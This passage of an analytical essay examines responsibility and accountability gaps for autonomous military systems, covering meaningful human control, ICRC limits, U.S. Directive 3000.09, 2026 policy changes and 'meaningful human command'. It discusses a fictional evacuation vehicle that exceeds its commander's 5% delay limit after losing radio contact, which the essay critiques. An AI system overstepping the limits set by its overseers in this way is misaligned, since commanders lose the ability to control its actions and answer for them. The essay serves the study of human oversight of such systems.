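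Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), offers a version of this reply that does not depend on fault. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer. The driver should acknowledge his part in the death, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be disrespectful. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

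Kiener argues that artificial intelligence produces too many responsible people. He imagines that Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fits the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash, because neither can use the other's contribution as an excuse. Real systems have dozens of such contributors. We cannot question them all, and it would be arbitrary to single out a few. Kiener suggests that people can ease this problem by volunteering to take responsibility, since others can then fairly hold them answerable.

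The solution is simpler in an army because commanders accepted overall responsibility when they took their posts. The child's father is therefore not being arbitrary if he begins with the commander.

Kiener's reply partly fills the moral accountability gap. The father has someone to ask, and that person owes him a response. But if everyone knows that the driver was not at fault, Kiener thinks the driver need only say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. A commander could give the same response, and the father would still not know why the vehicle chose the village.

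Kiener leaves the culpability gap open and doubts that it needs filling. Once people answer properly for what they did, he sees no further need for blame unless their answers reveal a fault. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that personal accountability matters because punishment deters future crimes, shows victims that a guilty party has been condemned, and helps to avoid collective blame. These are good reasons to search hard for a guilty person, but they do not justify punishing someone innocent when nobody is guilty, as in a true culpability gap.

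### Making the state answer and pay

A state or an army might be responsible as a body even if none of its members is to blame. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, a 2026 essay in Oxford Political Review, points out that autonomous weapons neither buy nor program themselves, and compares them with landmines. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia US$1.5 million for deaths and injuries caused by mines. The mines had kept working unattended, but the commission did not accept that this broke the chain of responsibility. It found fault with Eritrea's laying of the mines and with its conduct after the war.

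The comparison with mines is useful for supervision but less useful for deviation, because a mine stays where soldiers put it. A state that sends out a machine that can choose its own route knows less about where the harm will occur. The state can still take responsibility for deciding to use the machine, and it is in a better position than a local commander to test it beforehand.

State responsibility mainly fills the public accountability gap, because a state can appear before a commission, open its records and pay. A state can also narrow the active responsibility gap by giving named officials the duty to test the vehicle. State responsibility does not fill the culpability gap, since a state cannot feel guilt or go to prison. The Oxford Political Review essay places responsibility with generals and politicians, but they deserve blame as individuals only if they did something wrong, such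 as approving a vehicle they knew to be unreliable.

States owe reparations only for internationally wrongful acts, and the child's death may not have resulted from one. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) describes how autonomous weapons might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof thinks that nobody could or should be criminally liable in such cases. She turns instead to tort law, which lets victims claim damages for accidents. She argues that just as the Industrial Revolution spurred the growth of modern tort law, autonomous weapons may lead to international "war torts", for which states would have to pay.

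That proposal concerns weapons, so it might not cover an unarmed vehicle carrying casualties. In *War Torts*, a later article with the same short title, Crootof (2022) objects that nobody is currently liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however terrible, and proposes that states pay for this harm too. Under this proposal, the family could claim compensation whether or not the vehicle was a weapon.

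Compensation by itself fills none of the four gaps. The father would receive money, but perhaps no explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that asking who pays can distract from asking who is responsible, and that a rich organisation may accept the cost. But a well-designed scheme could narrow two of the gaps. A state that has to pay for every such death has a reason to demand better testing, which would help with active responsibility. Also requiring the state to disclose how the vehicle chose its route would help with public accountability.

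### Denying the gap or welcoming it

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies. If he is right, people can extend their ways of holding one another responsible to cases that involve machines, and there is no culpability gap. After the death in the village, they might withdraw the vehicle, correct its software and require its makers to explain themselves to the family. These steps would help with moral accountability, but Sparrow could still reply that correcting a machine is not punishing it, and that nobody has yet shown which person deserves the blame.

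Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace such disagreements to older debates about responsibility. One is over whether we blame people because they are already responsible, or whether they are responsible because our practices of blame make them so. If responsibility comes first, changing our practices cannot make anyone responsible who did not already meet the conditions for it, but if the practices come first, a society could decide that whoever sends such a vehicle takes on the blame for what it does. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. Armies already decide by rule which officer loses his post after an accident, but it is much less clear that a rule can decide who deserves moral blame.

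John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some of them are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses choices in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance. People who make such choices may suffer for it, and if they pass the choice to someone else, that person suffers instead. Handing the choice to a machine could reduce this suffering, but only if we accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. The vehicle on the valley road faces a choice like this. Two wounded soldiers may die if it waits, and it endangers the villagers if it drives on. A human driver might never get over either result.

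Danaher's argument fills none of the four gaps, but it gives a reason to leave the culpability gap open in some cases. It gives no reason to leave the father without an explanation, or to excuse the engineers from careful testing. It also fits badly with a case where the vehicle breaks a limit the commander set. He had already made the tragic choice when he put the village off limits and accepted that the casualties might die, and the vehicle then reversed his decision. Danaher's argument is stronger when the commander deliberately leaves the choice to the machine, but he can then be at fault for doing so, especially if he wanted to avoid answering for the choice himself.

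## The view that humans must control the decisions to use force

Danaher would accept that some deaths leave nobody to blame. Many diplomats, lawyers and campaigners would rather prevent such cases by limiting what a machine may decide. They argue that if a person decides to attack, that person can be held accountable for it, and nobody has to search for a culprit among the programmers, testers and officers.

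This requirement is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Governments could endorse the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. At the least, it excludes an arrangement in which an operator presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, because that operator causes the attack but has neither the information nor the options to decide anything.

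### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They began with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it can respond to good reasons for acting differently and is their own. An agoraphobic man who can't go outside to help someone fails the first test, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons well enough, but she fails the second test because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both tests to it under the names tracking and tracing.

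Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. They illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the program relied on the snow to identify them. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Good results are therefore not enough for tracking, which also depends on what the system would have done in different circumstances.

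The same problem could affect the vehicle that carries casualties. Suppose it avoided every village during its trials, but a faster road was always open. Until shelling closed the valley road, the testers would not know whether the vehicle was avoiding villages or just taking the fastest road.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or deploys the machine to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink.

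The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the moral decisions are the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had too little training and overestimates the weapon. Nobody meant any harm, and together they had all the knowledge they needed, but no one person meets the tracing condition. Unlike Matthias's gap, this one has an obvious remedy, which is to train the commander or have the programmers explain the weaknesses to him.

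Users also have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the collision-avoidance system will allow an override in an emergency. If the designers made that impossible to check, they may be responsible for a crash.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. She is guilty because she controls the weapon, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count as under meaningful human control since it does what she wants and she understands it.

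### Why control can require a change of plan

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system under human control has to change its behaviour when the relevant reasons change enough to "justify a change of plans". Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy an ammunition store at noon, and at two minutes to twelve some children climb into the yard. If the drone bombs on schedule, it carries out the plan but fails to track the commander's reasons, because he would have called off the attack if he had known about the children.

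Mission command works on a similar principle. Grant kept control of the campaign even though Sherman chose his own route, and he would have had less control over an officer who kept marching after the reason for the march no longer applied.

Tracking gives a clear answer when the valley road closes, because the commander wanted the casualties at the aid station and didn't care about the road itself. The answer is less clear for the village if the villagers have fled. The commander put the village off limits to protect them, so a vehicle that drives through the empty streets may seem to serve his reasons better than one that moves slowly along the ridge. But he may also have doubted that its cameras could tell an empty village from one whose inhabitants were hiding in their cellars, in which case he would still want the vehicle to stay out.

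Whether the breach is consistent with control therefore depends on whose reasons the vehicle should track, and which of those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they can be the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as those of the person who deploys the system. They accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given machine meets it, because choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision.

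For an army, this leaves too much open, because a vehicle could track its manufacturer's concern for delivery times but not the commander's concern for villagers. The sensible default is for the vehicle to track the commander's intent and limits, within the law, because the commander has to answer for the result. Even then, someone must write down what the commander wants in enough detail for engineers to test whether the vehicle responds to it.

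In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that existing robots could not do what the laws of war demand, such as distinguishing ordinary civilians from those who seem to have joined armed resistance. They left open whether later machines might. They also pointed out that engineers can improve control by simplifying a machine's surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes so that the cars never meet cyclists.

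### Limits an officer can check

Armies can restrict where and how they use a machine, even though they can rarely rebuild the battlefield. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It recommends a combination of limits on all others. The ICRC argues that because users of these weapons do not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of an attack, they need such limits to judge what a particular attack will do.

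| What the ICRC would limit | What the commander gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | Knowing what kind of thing the weapon will attack | It attacks a tank whose crew is trying to surrender |
| Area and scale of use | Knowing where harm can happen, and how much | People enter the area after launch |
| Duration | Less time for the situation to change | The situation changes within the hour |
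| Situations, for example to places without civilians | Fewer bystanders at risk | The information about civilians is out of date |
| Human supervision, with the power to intervene and switch the weapon off | A chance to stop a mistake | The weapon fires before the supervisor understands what is happening |

These limits leave some discretion over method. A weapon confined to a stretch of open sea for an hour could still choose its own course there, but it would not be allowed to change the limits. The ban on unpredictable weapons would also rule out many machines that keep learning during use.

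Miller, who is more willing to allow unpredictable weapons in restricted conditions, would base the standard of control on command responsibility. The law already requires a superior to have effective control over subordinates who make their own decisions, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Under this approach, courts would not expect a commander to watch every machine, just as they do not expect one to watch every soldier.

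Only part of that test applies to machines. The threat of punishment helps keep soldiers within their orders, but it can't deter a machine, so the machine's commander has to rely entirely on prevention, by testing it, restricting it and withdrawing it when it misbehaves. A standard modelled on command responsibility should therefore demand more of the commander before the mission than the law demands of an officer who sends out a patrol. Hepworth and colleagues take the comparison with a subordinate further, and would give the machine a mission and limits instead of continuous supervision.

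The commander also needs to know how programmers have encoded a limit. They can make entering the village a penalty that the route planner weighs against others, in which case a long enough delay to the casualties will outweigh it. Or they can exclude the village from the permitted routes, however long the delay. If the vehicle enters an excluded village anyway, investigators have only a few explanations to check: somebody failed to load the limit, the software was faulty, or the vehicle's position reading was wrong. That makes tracing easier. But the exclusion would also keep the vehicle out of an empty village when driving through would save two lives, so the army gives up some tracking.

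### When nobody can reach the machine

Human control looks impractical if the enemy jams the radio or an attack lasts only seconds. This is already a problem in the field. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed an armed drone, the V2U, in February 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the V2U can operate without radio control, and can reportedly find, select and attack targets with its own software. An army that followed a rule requiring a person to approve every strike might have drones that stop working whenever the enemy jams the radio.

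Some defenders of human control accept this disadvantage. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, thinks each attack must begin with a human operator's decision, made close to the time of the attack. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can exercise control before launch. If they follow NATO's targeting procedures, they will use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, the blame traces back to that decision.

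Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, since ordering officers to assess an autonomous weapon does not make them able to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would need to know before deploying such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and how well its operators had been trained.

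The reply works better against the problem of speed than against lost contact. A ship's captain who expects a missile attack can authorize the ship's guns to fire, for the next ten minutes, at anything approaching at missile speed from a certain direction. Little is likely to change in that time, but almost anything could change on a road while a drone circles above it for six hours without a radio link.

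Just Security gives an example that lies between these. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be responsible if they did so unlawfully.

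The commander could have settled this before launch by ordering the drones to return if the formation broke up, but only if someone had thought of that possibility. The machine needs a default for situations nobody anticipated. For a weapon, the best default is usually to stop attacking, since missing a target is often easier to remedy than killing a bystander. The casualty vehicle has no equally safe default, because the wounded may die if it stops to wait for instructions that never arrive. Limits set before launch are therefore easier to defend where doing nothing is safe.

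### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in its policy. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It doesn't require a person to approve each target or to watch the weapon throughout. According to Just Security, the U.S. mission to the United Nations in 2016 described the wording as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the situation.

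Other parts of the directive are more exact and resemble the ICRC's limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. This sets a default for situations nobody foresaw. If communications fail, the weapon can't get that input, so it must break off. The directive also refers to the commander's intent when it defines an unintended engagement, so the department treats that intent as one measure of whether an attack went wrong.

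Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A weapon may need another review if its software changes substantially or the armed forces want to use it in a very different environment. Reviewers must confirm that operators have adequate training and clear procedures for switching the weapon off. Requirements like these support tracing because they make it more likely that someone both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it.

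The review does not cover human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the vehicle in the village, even though that vehicle can kill a child.

A flexible standard is reasonable if officials record what level of judgement they thought appropriate for each weapon and why, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive also relies on a separate plan for the responsible use of artificial intelligence, which the department has been slow to carry out. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight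 office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. In February, the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which covers how the armed forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in a June report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future anticipates a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

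The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The chapter is about future systems, so its account and the official's can both be true. But they describe different roles for the commander, who would go from starting an attack to watching for a reason to stop one. Judging whether people can do that reliably requires evidence about human supervisors.

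On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on artificial intelligence in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists steerable and controllable systems and clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the updated directive should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

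Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask whether the department had analysed the risks of changing the rules so quickly. He worried about attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and about enemies manipulating hastily fielded weapons to cause such attacks. He valued the existing directive because it keeps weapons within geographical limits and lets people stop them.

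The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, it is moving ahead with the weapons themselves. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new autonomous warfare command to begin operating.

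### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The principles also advise policy-makers not to treat the technology as if it were human.

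The principles are less definite about control. They allow people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, so long as its use complies with the laws of war. Because they don't specify what a human must decide, or when, Asaro could read them as support for human approval of every attack, and Roorda could read them as support for limits set before launch.

The convention's members met again in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Anews reports that 163 states had backed a call in the General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument. On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

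The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and pointed to the growing risks from weapons that use AI. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible.

The United States, Russia and India have resisted a treaty in earlier rounds, arguing in different ways that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons and that new binding rules would be premature. American diplomats have added that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Competition is also a motive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American military leaders think the country may have to develop such weapons if its rivals do. Because the convention works by consensus, a few reluctant states can hold back a large majority.

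Existing law does apply, but that doesn't settle how much control it requires. A commander has to judge whether an attack will harm too many civilians, and he can't do this without knowing roughly where, when and what the weapon will strike. That is a good argument for limits on area, duration and targets, whether or not a treaty sets them. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons will be harder to write. Any weapon that can change its own plan is unpredictable to some degree, so the experts will have to decide how much a commander must be able to foresee.

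## The view that machines can be commanded as subordinates

Armies delegate to lieutenants even though no commander can foresee everything a lieutenant will do. Hepworth and colleagues think commanders can delegate to machines on similar terms. The commander would tell the machine what to achieve and why, set its limits, say when it must report, and leave the rest to it. They call this "meaningful human command" and want it to replace "meaningful human control".

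### Why command instead of control

Proponents of this view object to control mainly by arguing that it defeats the purpose of autonomy. They define meaningful human control as supervision, in which an operator can see what the system is doing, has time to understand it and can intervene. A machine supervised this way can act no faster than its operator can think, so an army gains little by making it autonomous. Supervision also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

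This is a good argument against continuous supervision, but many defenders of human control don't ask for that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a machine to respond to human reasons, whether or not anyone is watching it, and Roorda would have commanders set limits before launch. A commander who gives a machine a mission and limits does much the same thing. The two views differ more over what the machine may do when it reaches a limit and nobody answers the radio.

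Hepworth and colleagues do not expect anyone to predict all of a machine's actions. They want designers to give it constraints and preferences that match the legal, ethical and military considerations behind the commander's own decisions. Commanders would train with the machine to learn its weaknesses. Once it had a mission, the machine could divide up the work and delegate parts to other machines, and the commander's limits would still have to apply after every handover.

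### An evacuation by an autonomous vehicle

They illustrate the idea with a fictional vehicle much like the one on the valley road. An enemy munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Headquarters refuses to send an aircraft because of the threat from anti-aircraft weapons, and a conventional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle whose software the army had trained, tested and certified for such missions months earlier.

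The vehicle proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy is most likely to see it. The second runs off-road under trees, but debris may block it. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and could exhaust the vehicle's energy supply. After comparing travel times and the chances of detection and breakdown, the commander picks the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed.

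The order requires the vehicle to report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the main points back, as a human subordinate would.

The track is unusually dry, and the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and informs the commander, who agrees. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The way round would add 7% and increase the risk of a breakdown. The vehicle sends the commander this information and reports that the casualty is stable, but the message does not get through. It sends a second message saying it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately to save time. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle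 is partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold, but say it did so to serve the mission's larger purpose. They think a commander would expect the same of a human team.

### What changed when the message failed

The vehicle could decide for itself up to the 5% limit, but beyond that it had a duty to consult. The order uses only the word "notify", but a recommendation is useful only to someone who has yet to decide, which implies consultation. Hepworth and colleagues also describe the detour as originally unapproved. When the message failed, the vehicle went ahead as if the duty to consult gave it permission to act.

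A human driver might well have done the same, under the U.S. Army's rule that subordinates who cannot call first should act and report afterwards. But officers and their subordinates learn that rule in training, so a commander who says nothing about lost contact can expect people to follow it. The order to the vehicle did not include the rule. Someone must have designed the vehicle to relax its limits when it lost contact, and it isn't clear from the story whether the commander knew about this.

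Hepworth and colleagues call this a failsafe mode. Engineers usually use that term for a machine that does less when something breaks, such as a train that brakes when it loses its signal, but this vehicle is allowed to do more when its radio fails. The Pentagon's directive would instead require an autonomous weapon in this position to break off its attack. An enemy who knew about the vehicle's default could exploit it by blocking a track, jamming the radio and waiting beside the only detour.

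By the time the commander approved the detour, the vehicle was partway round, and turning back might have taken longer than going on. The commander therefore no longer had the choice that the order had reserved, and could authorise only the rest of the detour. An investigator who saw the approval but not the time of the vehicle's departure might conclude that the commander had chosen the route.

The 5% limit is unclear because the order does not specify whether to add delays together. On a one-hour journey, the limit is three minutes, and the detour adds a little over four. If the detour came on top of the earlier slowdown, the total delay was about 10%. If delays are counted separately, a vehicle might take several 4% detours without ever having to ask.

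### If the soldier had died

If the vehicle had broken down on the detour and the soldier had died before anyone got there, the commander would have had to answer to superiors for the death, as for anything else under their command. It is less clear that the commander would have deserved blame. Sending the vehicle was reasonable given the alternatives, but failing to say what it should do without radio contact was less reasonable, because radios often fail in battle and this enemy had good reason to jam them.

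The designers would have to explain why they let the vehicle exceed a limit after losing contact, and the officials who certified it would have to explain why they accepted this. If they had warned commanders about the default, most of the fault would lie with the commander for not changing it; otherwise, more of the fault would be theirs. The commander's approval matters less because the vehicle had already set off. But a commander who approved the rest of the route despite the warning about a breakdown, when soldiers could still have gone to meet the vehicle, would be at fault for that decision.

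Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous systems create no real accountability gap, because people decide to deploy them. They would hold the military unit accountable through its existing rules and doctrine. A unit can submit to an inquiry, but investigators will need to know which person set the 5% limit and which person wrote the rule for lost contact. The army should record both names before the vehicle leaves.

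The commander could also have settled the matter in the order. If the soldier was likely to die without quick surgery, and the ground was fairly safe, the commander might have said:

> If you cannot reach me, keep trying for one minute. Then choose a detour yourself, provided that you stay under cover and your total delay is no more than 15% of the planned time. If no detour meets both conditions, go back to where you last had contact and ask. Report any detour as soon as you can reach me.

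If the soldier could wait, and the country beyond the track was dangerous or unknown, a stricter order would have been better:

> If you cannot reach me, do not start a detour that would take your total delay above 5%. Go back to where you last had contact and ask me. If I have not answered after three minutes, bring the casualty back to the medic.

The figures are only examples, and the medic's estimate of how long the soldier could survive should determine the real ones. The soldier might die under either order, but the commander would have decided which risk to take and could explain that decision to the soldier's family.

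### Bunker's test of the seven principles

Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic about machines than Robert Bunker, an American security scholar who compared machines with the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). In the paper's abstract in Small Wars Journal, Bunker writes that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, quotes his explanation that no military theorist had imagined armed robots.

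Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, summarises Bunker's reason for each verdict.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict | Hepworth and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, because an algorithm can perform a task well | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes, because a machine can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | In part: logical understanding, but no moral understanding | Yes, if the machine has a working model of the mission |
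| Commander's intent | In part, for well-defined problems | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part, for well-defined problems | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part, for well-defined problems | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mutual trust | No, because trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience | No, but commanders can have confidence in the machine |

Some of Bunker's conclusions depend on the state of technology when he wrote. Computers had already beaten people at chess, go and poker, which have fixed rules, but he thought that people were still much better at handling the complexity of a battlefield. Better software could overturn his conclusions about intent, orders and initiative. His conclusions about moral understanding and trust are harder to overturn because they rest on machines' lack of empathy and moral feeling, which better route planning would not supply.

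Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine needs a working model of the objective, the limits and the commander's intent, not a person's understanding of the mission. They also credit the vehicle in their story with disciplined initiative, because nobody had programmed it for that particular fallen tree and it produced a response by combining simpler actions in light of the commander's intent.

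This account usefully describes what initiative in a machine would involve, but it is not evidence that any machine has it. The vehicle succeeds because the authors wrote the story that way, and they acknowledge that its abilities are fictional. They also report that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand. Their "yes" for shared understanding is therefore premature. Tests of real systems would be better grounds for changing Bunker's verdicts.

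Both assessments overstate a machine's ability to accept risk. A machine can calculate a 10% chance of breaking down, but it has nothing to lose if it does. Under mission command, accepting a risk also means being prepared to answer for it. In the evacuation, the vehicle estimated the risk, the commander accepted it and the soldier bore it. When the vehicle went past its limit, it raised the risk above the level the commander had accepted.

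Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommends the same seven principles for autonomous weapons, which seems to contradict Bunker. But Michael, a U.S. Air Force major, values them as guidance for the commander, who remains the ultimate decision-maker, while Bunker asked whether the machine could live up to them. An officer can therefore accept both conclusions, giving a machine a clear purpose and clear limits without expecting it to be a good subordinate.

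### Confidence in place of trust

Trust under mission command is mutual, and Hepworth and colleagues agree with Bunker that a machine cannot return a commander's trust. They think it is enough for the commander to have confidence in the machine, based on experience of its reliability and limited to defined bounds.

A lieutenant will use his initiative only if he trusts his superior not to punish honest mistakes. Otherwise, he will wait for instructions. A machine's action doesn't depend on such trust, because it has no career to protect and will act whenever its software permits.

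The commander's side of the relationship is harder to replace. Mark McCallum, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that trust between soldiers also depends on institutions, which set standards for recruitment and training and keep testing people. He would build trust in machines in a similar way, modelled on military aviation. Aviation mostly separates the engineering rules for aircraft from the rules for training crews. Because a machine that learns would fall under both, McCallum thinks the armed forces will need new authorities to approve its training data. They might also have to retest the machine as it learns or as its surroundings change.

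Testing a machine gives a commander confidence in it only for conditions similar to those tested, but a commander who trusts a lieutenant also trusts her to handle situations new to them both. To justify confidence in a machine's discretion, testers would have to block its roads, cut its radio and give it orders whose purpose and limits conflict.

Soldiers may not share the commander's confidence in a machine, even a well-tested one. Michael cites a survey in which troops who direct air strikes regarded drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. Those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them, so some of the distrust may fade with use. McCallum doubts that all of it will. He suspects that people whose lives are at stake, or who could be held legally liable, will rely on their bonds with other people.

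Troops can also trust a machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had become attached to him, when in fact a software quirk made it favour a familiar beacon. The mistake does no harm on a supply run, but soldiers who believed it might count on the vehicle to come back for the sergeant under fire.

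### Writing the decision down beforehand

In the evacuation, nobody had told the vehicle what the commander wanted if the radio failed. In *Meaningful Human Command*, which introduced the term, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that officers make such decisions in advance and sign them. She is concerned with machines that people cannot supervise properly because there are too many of them, they act too fast (as in cyber defence), or they act so slowly that people stop paying attention (as on a long undersea patrol). Careful moral reasoning is slow, so she would have people do it before the mission.

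The result would be an advance control directive. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide for themselves. These care directives appeared in the 1970s and let patients refuse measures such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life.

A team would prepare the control directive. The team would include the commander, lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision and adjust what the machine may do. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the machine in detail. More senior officers would need to understand its main decision points and would generally accept ultimate responsibility for using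 it.

The directive would describe the machine's abilities, weaknesses, operating conditions and permitted missions. It would also state the legal rules, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine and what records to keep. One part would separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. If the evacuation vehicle had come with such a document, investigators would have known whether the designers or the commander chose the rule for lost contact.

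Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes that disable a ship and automatic defences against cyber attacks. She does not endorse any particular autonomous weapon, but thinks any justified use should have a directive. Commanders would also have to decide when a machine should do nothing. For example, if an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission passes a stranded boat, someone should already have decided whether it may reveal its position to help.

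A directive would apply for a specified period in which nobody can intervene. Devitt's list of what it should contain has no rule for ending it early, and it needs one. A patient who recovers the ability to decide no longer needs her medical directive, and a machine should likewise return to its commander's direct orders when contact resumes. The directive should also lapse if someone changes the software or if the machine leaves the conditions for which the commander approved it. It must also specify a final action, because a drone may be in flight when the directive lapses.

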